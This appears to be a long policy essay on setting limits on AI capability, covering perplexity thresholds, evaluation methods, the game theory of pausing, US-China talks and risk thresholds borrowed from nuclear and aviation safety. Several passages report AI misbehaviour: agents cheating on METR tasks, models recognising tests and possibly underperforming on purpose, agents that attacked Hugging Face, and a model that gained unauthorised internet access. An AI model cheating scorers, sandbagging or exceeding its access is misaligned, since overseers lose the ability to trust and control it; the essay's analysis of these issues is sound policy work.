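Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, supported OpenAI's disclosure and published a score for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested the model on OpenAI's code and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because Microsoft used the same test text and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suleyman said Microsoft's access to the test text was a special case, and that companies with other tokenizers might need a different unit.

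In the stock report, for example, the model above gave "order more oak" a total probability of 1/64 over three tokens, which is a perplexity of 4. Another model might give the phrase the same total probability but split it into six tokens. Its perplexity would be 2, although it predicted the text no better. Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the number of bits by the length of the text in bytes. A probability of 1/64 is 6 bits and the phrase is 14 bytes long, so both models score 0.43.

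Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the change in tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He thinks it is fine if scores can't be compared between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company is already informative. That is enough for a public record of progress, but a common limit requires comparable scores, since a limit of 0.75 would otherwise be stricter for some companies than for others.

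A limit would also give companies an incentive to cheat by keeping their models' perplexity high, whereas until now they might have cheated by training on the test text to lower it. A company could leave the kind of text the inspectors used out of pretraining and teach the model that material later. It could also flatten the model's probabilities. Lowering the probability of the right word from 90% to 60%, for example, would raise the log-perplexity on that word from 0.11 to 0.51 without changing the model's first choice.

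An outside inspector would therefore need:

- the base model, and the probability it gives to each token. Companies seldom offer either to customers, and a model's written answers are no substitute.
- a secret collection of recent text on many subjects that no AI company owns. OpenAI's code fails this test, because OpenAI could train on it and a rival that trained on little code would look weaker than it was.
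- a common unit such as bits per byte.
- the right to adjust the model's probabilities and train it briefly, to find out whether its developer had raised the score artificially.
- measurements at intervals during pretraining, so that a developer could stop before it crossed the limit.

Measuring a model's perplexity would take little computing time, and no one would have to judge the quality of an answer. Inspectors with the access needed to measure it could probably agree on the result, but they would still disagree about how dangerous a model with that perplexity was.

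### How test scores depend on the method

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic prefers capability tests, although he complains that it hasn't named a specific one. Task tests measure reasoning and tool use, which perplexity leaves out, as well as things people care about, such as whether a model can break into a browser. But a score depends on the model's software, its budget and the marking rules as well as on the model itself.

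ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. A law that banned systems scoring above 80% would have banned Astra or allowed it, depending on which software the law specified.

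Testing with the standard software is fairer for comparing rival models. For setting a limit, the higher score from better software is more useful, since an attacker may have that software too. If the model scores below 100% on a test, even the higher score may understate what it can do, since a programmer could soon write software that improves the result.

A measurement of capability depends as much on how the test is marked as on the software. KIberblick describes SWE-CoWork, a test from November in which the best coding agents passed almost two thirds of the individual checks but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks. A furniture maker that needs an order system would care more about the number of completed tasks, because it can't use a system that nearly works. A regulator worried about hacking might care more about the share of checks passed, because a criminal can finish an attack that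 an agent has nearly completed.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, its estimate for Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher if METR counts a successful cheat as a success rather than a failure. METR had also warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher estimates are unreliable.

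The highest estimate is more than 24 times the lowest. METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to KIberblick. At that rate, it would take more than 16 months of progress to change the estimate as much as the choice of how to count cheating does.

It isn't clear whether a capability test should count cheating as a success or a failure. An agent that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but finding a hidden answer or tricking the scorer is a skill that matters a great deal to anyone who has to control the agent. A regulator could report the two abilities separately and set one limit for honest work and another for getting around restrictions.

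### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may be weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. It could fail on purpose to hide a dangerous skill, or follow rules that it would break elsewhere.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell when they are being tested. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing.

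The result shows that many tests were easy to recognise, even for a model from early 2025. It doesn't show that Gemini changed its behaviour, because a model can recognise a test when asked without acting on that knowledge. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase further as log-perplexity approaches 0.70, and current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well. Task tests would then become less reliable at about the point where he expects new abilities to appear.

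Perplexity is probably less vulnerable to deliberate underperformance. Inspectors would measure it on a base model, which has less reason to underperform because its developer has not yet trained it to pursue tasks. This advantage would shrink if developers mixed task training with pretraining, which Pachocki says new algorithms allow.

### When a developer cannot rule it out

With measurements this uncertain, a developer may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August, OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. METR's November review was similarly inconclusive about the whole field. According to KIberblick, the review found that public data don't rule out a drastic acceleration of AI research in the next few years.

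The rules then have to say who must prove what. Suppose that a regulator tests 100 models, of which 10 have a dangerous ability. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the limit | 4 | 3 |
| Inconclusive | 5 | 27 |
| Clearly below the limit | 1 | 60 |

If the regulator has to prove that a model is above the limit, it can stop only the seven models whose results are clearly above it, and six dangerous models go ahead. If each developer has to prove that its model is below the limit, only one dangerous model goes ahead, but 30 safe ones are blocked. Better tests would produce fewer inconclusive results, so the burden of proof would matter less.

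The burden of proof also affects how hard companies look for danger. A company that may proceed until someone proves its model dangerous has a reason to run short, easy tests. OpenAI's failure to monitor the agents that attacked Hugging Face shows that a company can underestimate its own model without intending to deceive anyone. A company that has to prove its model safe will pay for longer tests, but it also has a reason to choose tests of dangerous capabilities that the model will fail. If the developer pays and an outside body designs and runs the tests, neither incentive has much effect.

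No developer can prove that a model is completely unable to carry out an attack, because a clean test record leaves room for rare successes. Even 300 failed attacks in a row are consistent with a success rate of about 1 in 100, and at that rate someone who ran 1,000 copies of the model could expect ten successes. A law that required developers to rule out danger would ban almost every capable model, so legislators would have to state how much testing is enough and what success rate is too high.

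The principles that OpenAI published on 30 November require developers to prove that their safeguards work, but don't specify who must show that a model has reached a threshold. With Astra, OpenAI decided that doubt about whether the model had reached one was enough to justify stricter controls. This seems right for measures that are easy to undo. If the model turns out to be weaker than feared, the developer can remove the extra monitoring a month later.

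Supporters of a fixed limit could allow for doubt about the measurements by leaving a margin for error. They can't add safeguards instead, because their limit forbids the model altogether. If they thought a time horizon of 240 hours was dangerous and the measurements could be wrong by a factor of 24, they would have to set the limit at 10 hours. Developers would correctly object that this bans many harmless models. Those who think a single dangerous model could be fatal would accept those bans.

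### Evidence that a measure predicts danger

OpenAI matched abilities to perplexity scores after it had seen the abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance. He forecast "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but didn't specify which ones, so his forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

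A better test would start with a specific forecast, published before the model exists. Researchers might predict that a model at 0.70 will complete at least half of a set of browser attacks that every current model fails. Outside testers would then spend months trying to get the model to complete those attacks, using the best software they could build. If abilities improve every year, almost any number that falls every year will appear to predict them, so the forecast would also have to be more accurate than one based only on the date or on training compute.

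With Microsoft's score, researchers could also compare MAI-2 Base with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from a different company but has a similar perplexity. They could give both models the same later training and then test how good each is at hacking. If the two were equally good, that would suggest that perplexity tracks something general. If one were far better, the same perplexity limit would allow one company to build a much more dangerous model than the other.

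Researchers could also learn from existing models, since developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during pretraining. If OpenAI has copies at 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, it could give each the same later training and the same mathematics problems. If the number solved rose steadily, a regulator could watch for warning signs and stop a run in time. If it jumped at 0.76, the earlier scores would have given no warning, and a safe limit would have to be well short of any level at which testers had found danger.

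The same experiment should cover hacking and biology, since the ability to prove theorems may develop differently from the ability to plan an attack. Successful forecasts for several dangerous skills, on models from several companies, would be strong evidence that a measure works. Forecasts would be less reliable for a model more capable than any in the experiment, particularly if it was also better at recognising when it was being tested.

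## Whether competitors and states would keep to a limit

Even if inspectors could measure every model's power exactly, developers might not keep to a limit. A developer that stops while its rival continues may lose customers, staff and any say over how the rival uses its more capable system.

### Two developers and a limit

Suppose two developers reach a limit, and each can either stop or proceed to superintelligence. Each scores the possible outcomes: 100 if it gets to superintelligence first and stays in control, 30 if its rival does, 65 if both stop and later share the benefits, and 0 for a catastrophe. If both proceed, each is equally likely to be first.

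Whether competitors and states keep to a limit depends on how dangerous they think it is to proceed. In a March 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives illustrative odds of extinction for two countries: 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The low-risk column in this table uses 5%, 10% and 2% instead. All these odds and the table's scores are invented.

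| What the two developers do | Score if the risk seems low | Score at Carlsmith's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 63.7 | 58.5 |
| It proceeds and the rival holds | 95 | 50 |
| It holds and the rival proceeds | 27 | 12 |
| Both proceed | 61 | 31 |

If the risk seems low, a developer does better by proceeding whatever its rival does. Both therefore proceed and score 61, although each would score 63.7 if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At Carlsmith's odds, a developer should still proceed if its rival does, but if its rival holds, it should hold too, because holding scores 58.5 and proceeding scores 50. This is a stag hunt, in which both sides can cooperate without being forced to, as long as each trusts the other.

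Fear of the outcome can lead two competing developers to keep to a limit, but only if both are afraid. If one thinks the risk is low, it will exceed the limit, and the other then does better by exceeding it too, however frightened it is.

Penalties can give competitors a reason to keep to a limit even if they don't fear the danger of exceeding it. In the low-risk column, a penalty of more than 31.3 points makes keeping to the limit the better choice when the rival does the same, and a penalty of more than 34 points makes it the better choice whatever the rival does. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the penalties have to be twice as large.

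Verification helps in a different way in each column. At Carlsmith's odds, a developer should hold if it thinks its rival is at least 69% likely to hold, so inspections may be enough if they make the rival's promise believable. In the low-risk column, inspections help only if the rival can respond to what inspectors find. A developer that expects its rival to notice and follow should hold, because it scores 63.7 by holding and 61 by breaking the limit. But if the rival doesn't notice in time, breaking the limit scores 95, so holding is the better choice only if the rival would notice in time in more than 92% of cases.

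Carlsmith warns that pessimism about rivals can be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so, a country that says a race is certain gives the other side a good reason to start one.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. Carlsmith calls this kind of restraint "burning a lead". It is easier to keep to than an unconditional promise to stop, but it provides the least time when the race is closest, because a company that is two weeks ahead can pause for only about two weeks before losing its lead.

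In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. All the leading companies would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

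OpenAI has slowed down in response to alarming behaviour by its own systems. Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face forced the company to pause training. In September, after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These pauses show that a leading developer will accept some competitive disadvantage, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop at a limit set in advance, before anything had gone wrong.

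Anthropic's decision to move the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January is better evidence of that, because no incident caused the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up about half of it.

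Google kept up its pace of releases. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's latest gains to self-improvement. But releases are a poor guide to whether a rival is exploiting a delay in training, because the new Gemini models had presumably been in training long before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic itself also released two models on 9 November.

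Outsiders have no way to check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait, since Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checks the wait or logs which research jobs used the new model. If Google can't verify the delay, it has little reason to believe that Anthropic is keeping to it, and so little reason to delay as well.

It is also hard to tell how much the delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may not have minded the delay, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, which could have raised the price.

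### The administration's case against limits

President Trump rejects limits on AI. In September, he told the UN General Assembly that superintelligence, his new name for AI in general, will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that he would not "stifle growth" of it, Common Dreams reported. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

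There is a serious argument against a limit. If AI will do as much for people as industrialisation did, keeping to a limit means giving up enormous benefits to prevent a harm that may never happen. The limit may not even prevent the harm, because a rival that ignores it can build the same system, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The country that stopped would lose the benefits and have no influence over how the rival used its lead. In the payoff table, keeping to the limit while the rival proceeds is the worst outcome in both columns. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable".

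But "whoever wins AI wins" assumes that the winner can control what it has built. At Carlsmith's odds, the country that builds it first has only an even chance of survival. The argument about rivals also gives no reason to reject a limit that everyone keeps. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that covered all relevant parties. If he would, his objection is about compliance, and better verification could answer it. Inspections wouldn't change his mind if he opposes even that pause, because he thinks the lost benefits matter more or that developers can build AI safely.

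The administration has also held back AI models itself. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both companies obeyed, which supports Carlsmith's view that a government can make companies within its borders keep to a limit. He compares this with aviation and nuclear power, where governments already require companies to prove that their designs are safe. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules may be a good place to start, before an international agreement. But a country may find such rules hard to keep if its rivals don't have them.

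### How long a lead lasts

Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

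The UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A developer that stops at a limit by itself could therefore expect anyone to be able to download an equally powerful model as little as four months later. The limit would then restrict that developer but not the people most likely to misuse the technology.

These estimates could overstate the downside of a slowdown, because Chinese companies learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese companies train on American models' answers, adopt methods that others have already tested, and buy training data after its price has fallen. The article estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow in these ways. If American companies kept new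 models from the public for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months' worth of models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. However, this would only delay releases, and capability would keep growing inside the American companies.

A limit on American computation would shorten the American lead over China, but probably not eliminate it. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which is worth a lead of about 13 months without copying, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Each further step in capability requires multiplying computation, so each halving of the advantage shortens the lead by roughly the same number of months. Four halvings would remove a 16-fold advantage, so each shortens the lead by about three and a quarter months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*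 uses an older estimate, in which a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. On that estimate, giving up half of American computing power would shorten the lead by about four to seven months.

Nobody knows exactly how much Chinese companies gain by copying, and the amount may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around this. On present estimates, the United States could probably slow down alone for several months without losing its lead, which is long enough to test a safeguard properly, but it could not pause for years. A single company has less time than the country because its closest rivals are other American companies.

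### What states could check

A longer pause would work only if other countries took part and there were a way to catch any that cheated. In July, researchers from AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately. The tools for checking hardware are closest to being ready.

Advanced chips are expensive and specialised, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Scher and colleagues propose that states locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden data centres through purchase records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors with continuous access to known data centres would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Their draft would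 ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

By Aguirre's figures for the H100, someone with 16 hidden chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while someone with 1,000 would need 12 days. Inspectors could therefore miss a few chips without much harm, but they would have to find every hidden warehouse of chips.

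States have no comparable way to check research on algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leading developer has paused, a secret project with much less computing power can catch up through better algorithms alone:

| Secret project's computing power, as a share of the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
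|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

These times assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. A pause would probably slow research by leaving fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems for at least a few years by monitoring chips, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades. He compares enforcing a pause with enforcing the treaty against biological weapons, which had no effective inspections. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme for years after signing it.

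An agreement that lets developers proceed once they have proved their safeguards work is harder for states to run than a complete halt. To judge whether an American model is safe, an international body might need to see how its developer built it. If some of the inspectors are Chinese, or secretly work for China, the United States would expect the developer's methods to leak. Stolen methods could speed up any secret project and shorten the pause. A national regulator avoids most of this problem because it can keep one company's secrets from another.

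Inspections also work only while governments allow them. If a country expelled the inspectors, other states would need a way to respond. Carlsmith mentions the possibility of building approved data centres where other states could attack them if the agreement broke down. That would make cheating less attractive, but also make a dispute over AI more likely to lead to war.

### When restraint backfires

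Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI development but thinks they could do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. A national regulator can approve models without owning any, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them, but no such neutral body exists between rival states. If states merged all advanced AI work into one project, or let one country enforce the rules with overwhelming military force, whoever controlled that project or military could abuse it. To be sure nobody was working on better algorithms, a government might also need surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

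Restraint could also help authoritarian states overtake democracies, either because only the democracies kept to the limit or because an agreement gave their rivals time and information. Carlsmith thinks some safety advocates dismiss this danger too quickly. A badly designed limit could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, or delay progress that then came too fast for society to adapt.

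He still argues against giving up, because if humanity needs more time to survive, a policy of never slowing down amounts to a plan to die. He wants governments to build the ability to slow AI down before they know whether they will need it, and to keep weighing the downsides if they use it. This seems right given the uncertainty, since chip tracking and inspections take years to set up. Preparing them wouldn't commit anyone to a pause, though the same tools could make an unwise pause easier to impose.

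### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but they haven't agreed on a limit. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that each side would use it to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against "illusions" about their differences. Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

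At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But it limits what AI may do rather than how powerful it can be, and neither country has explained how the other could verify its compliance.

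Export controls make a limit on capability harder to negotiate. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Amodei wants to keep such controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. The controls lengthen the American lead, which gives the United States more time to slow down alone, but they also make American talk of safety look like an attempt to hold China back. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as such an attempt. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chip disputes remained unresolved after the meeting and that the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

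The alert channel could still be useful. If each side reports real incidents, the other may come to share its fear of the outcome and have more reason to believe its promises. In the payoff table, those changes make it possible for both sides to keep to the limit without a penalty.

### Agreements between companies

American companies could try to agree on a limit without waiting for either government, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If the furniture maker and its rivals agreed to sell no new chairs until they had tested a glue, the new chairs might be safer, but the companies would also be protected from competition and could charge more for their old chairs. An agreement to delay new AI models would raise the same concern.

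A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend than one on when to train them, since companies could use the same tests and still compete.

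The antitrust question has become more urgent since Amodei's September essay, which Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, suggest opened a new phase in the discussion of AI. Anthropic could delay its own training run without antitrust risk because it made the decision alone. A promise to hold only if Google and OpenAI also hold is closer to an agreement, but it is also the promise most likely to work in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to hold if the others do. As of December 2026, how a court would treat such a pact remains unsettled. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, or by imposing the limit itself so that the companies wouldn't have to agree on one.

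## How much risk is acceptable

If Congress imposed a limit on AI itself, it would have to decide how much harm the limit may allow. Only a total ban removes all the risk, so anyone who sets a looser limit accepts some chance of disaster, even if they never state that chance as a number. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards against severe harm but gives no figure for the risk that may remain.

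### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. For example, the furniture maker might accept at most a 1% chance per year that its purchasing agent loses more than $50,000. A capability threshold describes something the agent can do, such as forging an invoice that would fool the clerk. That skill makes the agent more dangerous, but how much more depends on who uses the agent, how carefully the clerk checks and how much money is in the account.

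Multiplying probability by severity gives a single figure for risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year, and so does a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills one person. Regulators more often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, and some are much stricter about the large ones.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that AI companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. A company that skips the first step may set a strict limit on hacking and a lax one on biology without noticing, because it has no common measure of risk for comparing them. It may also see a worrying risk estimate and only then decide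 that the risk is acceptable. Companies seem to consider mostly whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely that is, so their thresholds can be too strict or too loose.

The three researchers think risk estimates are too unreliable to settle decisions alone. AI has caused few serious incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. Testing a model's abilities is hard, but easier than estimating how many people it will harm.

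At least one developer has made little progress towards setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they state the risk they will tolerate as a probability and a severity, and one company scored 0%. It scored 10% on an easier criterion, which asks companies to describe scenarios and give their probabilities, but only because it had expressed hope that its work would encourage research on quantifying risks.

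### The American nuclear safety goals

Nuclear regulators also had little data when they had to decide how much risk was acceptable. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Hossein Nourbakhsh's history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how they chose their numerical safety goals. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to decide what that meant. Until 1975, nobody had a method for calculating the risk from the most common type of reactor.

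Experts proposed numbers before they had the method. In 1973, the regulator's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1976, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same figure but applied it to a much worse accident, comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The number alone was therefore little guide to how safe a reactor had to be.

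After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the committee drafted a fuller set of goals. For cancer deaths, it used coal as a benchmark. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity and a goal of fewer than two. The commission then held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics, published a draft in 1982 and tried out a revised version for two years. During the trial, its staff reviewed a few of their past decisions and found that the goals mostly would not have changed them.

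The commission adopted its final goals in 1986. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in other accidents, and a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. For example, if other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the plant could add a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. The baseline risks came from death statistics, but the 0.1% was a judgement. Many in the industry had wanted 1%. The commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry, and accepted that a plant could exceed it without adding a significant risk.

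The goals left out sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring that risk. This is a serious gap in the precedent for AI, since many of the feared disasters would be deliberate. The goals also covered deaths but not ruined land. The advisory committee had discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies but proposed no limit. The Fukushima accident in 2011 showed how much harm a death count can leave out.

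The commission never required each plant to meet the goals. NRC staff have since explained that the 1986 statement was not a regulation, although it influenced how they judged new rules. Koessler and colleagues propose a similarly modest role for risk thresholds in AI.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain's figures originated in a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). By late July of that year, 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament.

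HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk to get some benefit, as long as they trust that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk if they are willing to take it more or less as it is. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended the approach to other hazards, gives these boundaries for one person's yearly risk of death:

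| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable, apart from exceptional cases |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE chose these levels with everyday risks in mind. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, and 1 in a million is about the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The Independent reported that HSE was stricter about new nuclear stations, for which it set a maximum of 1 in 100,000.

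HSE says its upper limits reflect international agreements and were meant for the activities that are hardest to control. Risks in most industries are far below them. In 1999–2000, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in farming, forestry and fishing (not counting fishing at sea), and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. The limits therefore "rarely bite", and the main constraint in practice is the rule for the middle band, which requires a company to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule would probably require monitoring like OpenAI's, which added about 20% to the computation it covered, if it removed even a small chance of thousands of deaths.

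HSE based its limit for accidents that kill many people at once on a political decision about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where several industrial plants stood close to homes. After Parliament had discussed studies of the danger and the companies had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE concluded from this case that an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen at a major industrial site no more than once in 5,000 years. It warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam, and AI differs from a chemical plant even more than a dam does.

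Public concern can also lead a government to regulate a low risk. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The historical risk from such activities was low, but the public wanted providers to need a licence, and the government introduced one in 1996. People hold those who look after children to a higher standard than one based on the death rate alone.

### Aviation's one in a billion

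The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance says that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. This limit is usually derived from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Engineers then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults, an arbitrary round number, and divided the risk equally among them, which gave 1 in a billion for each.

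Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk of a crash from the failure rates of parts. If three independent devices each fail once in 1,000 hours and all three have to fail in the same hour to cause a crash, the risk is 1 in a billion per hour. This works because engineers have seen thousands of similar devices fail and can check whether one event, such as a fire, could disable all three.

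These precedents suggest how AI regulators could choose an acceptable level of risk, but they don't provide a number to copy. In each case, someone compared the new risk with risks that people already lived with, and in the nuclear cases the regulator published the result and asked for objections. The levels themselves vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

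### From a tolerable risk to a limit on capability

To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a regulator needs a model of how the harm would come about. Suppose it decides that the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 1,000 people should be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. In the simplest model, three things have to happen: someone makes a serious attempt, the safeguards fail, and the attack succeeds with the system's help. The yearly risk is then:

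chance of an attempt × chance that safeguards fail × chance of success

Suppose the chance of a serious attempt in a given year is 0.5, and the safeguards fail 2% of the time. The highest tolerable chance of success is:

0.0001 / (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%

If the safeguards fail 20% of the time, the limit falls to 0.1%. The same tolerance for harm therefore allows very different levels of capability:

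| How often safeguards fail | Highest tolerable chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Always (no safeguards) | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1% |
| 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.02% | 100% |

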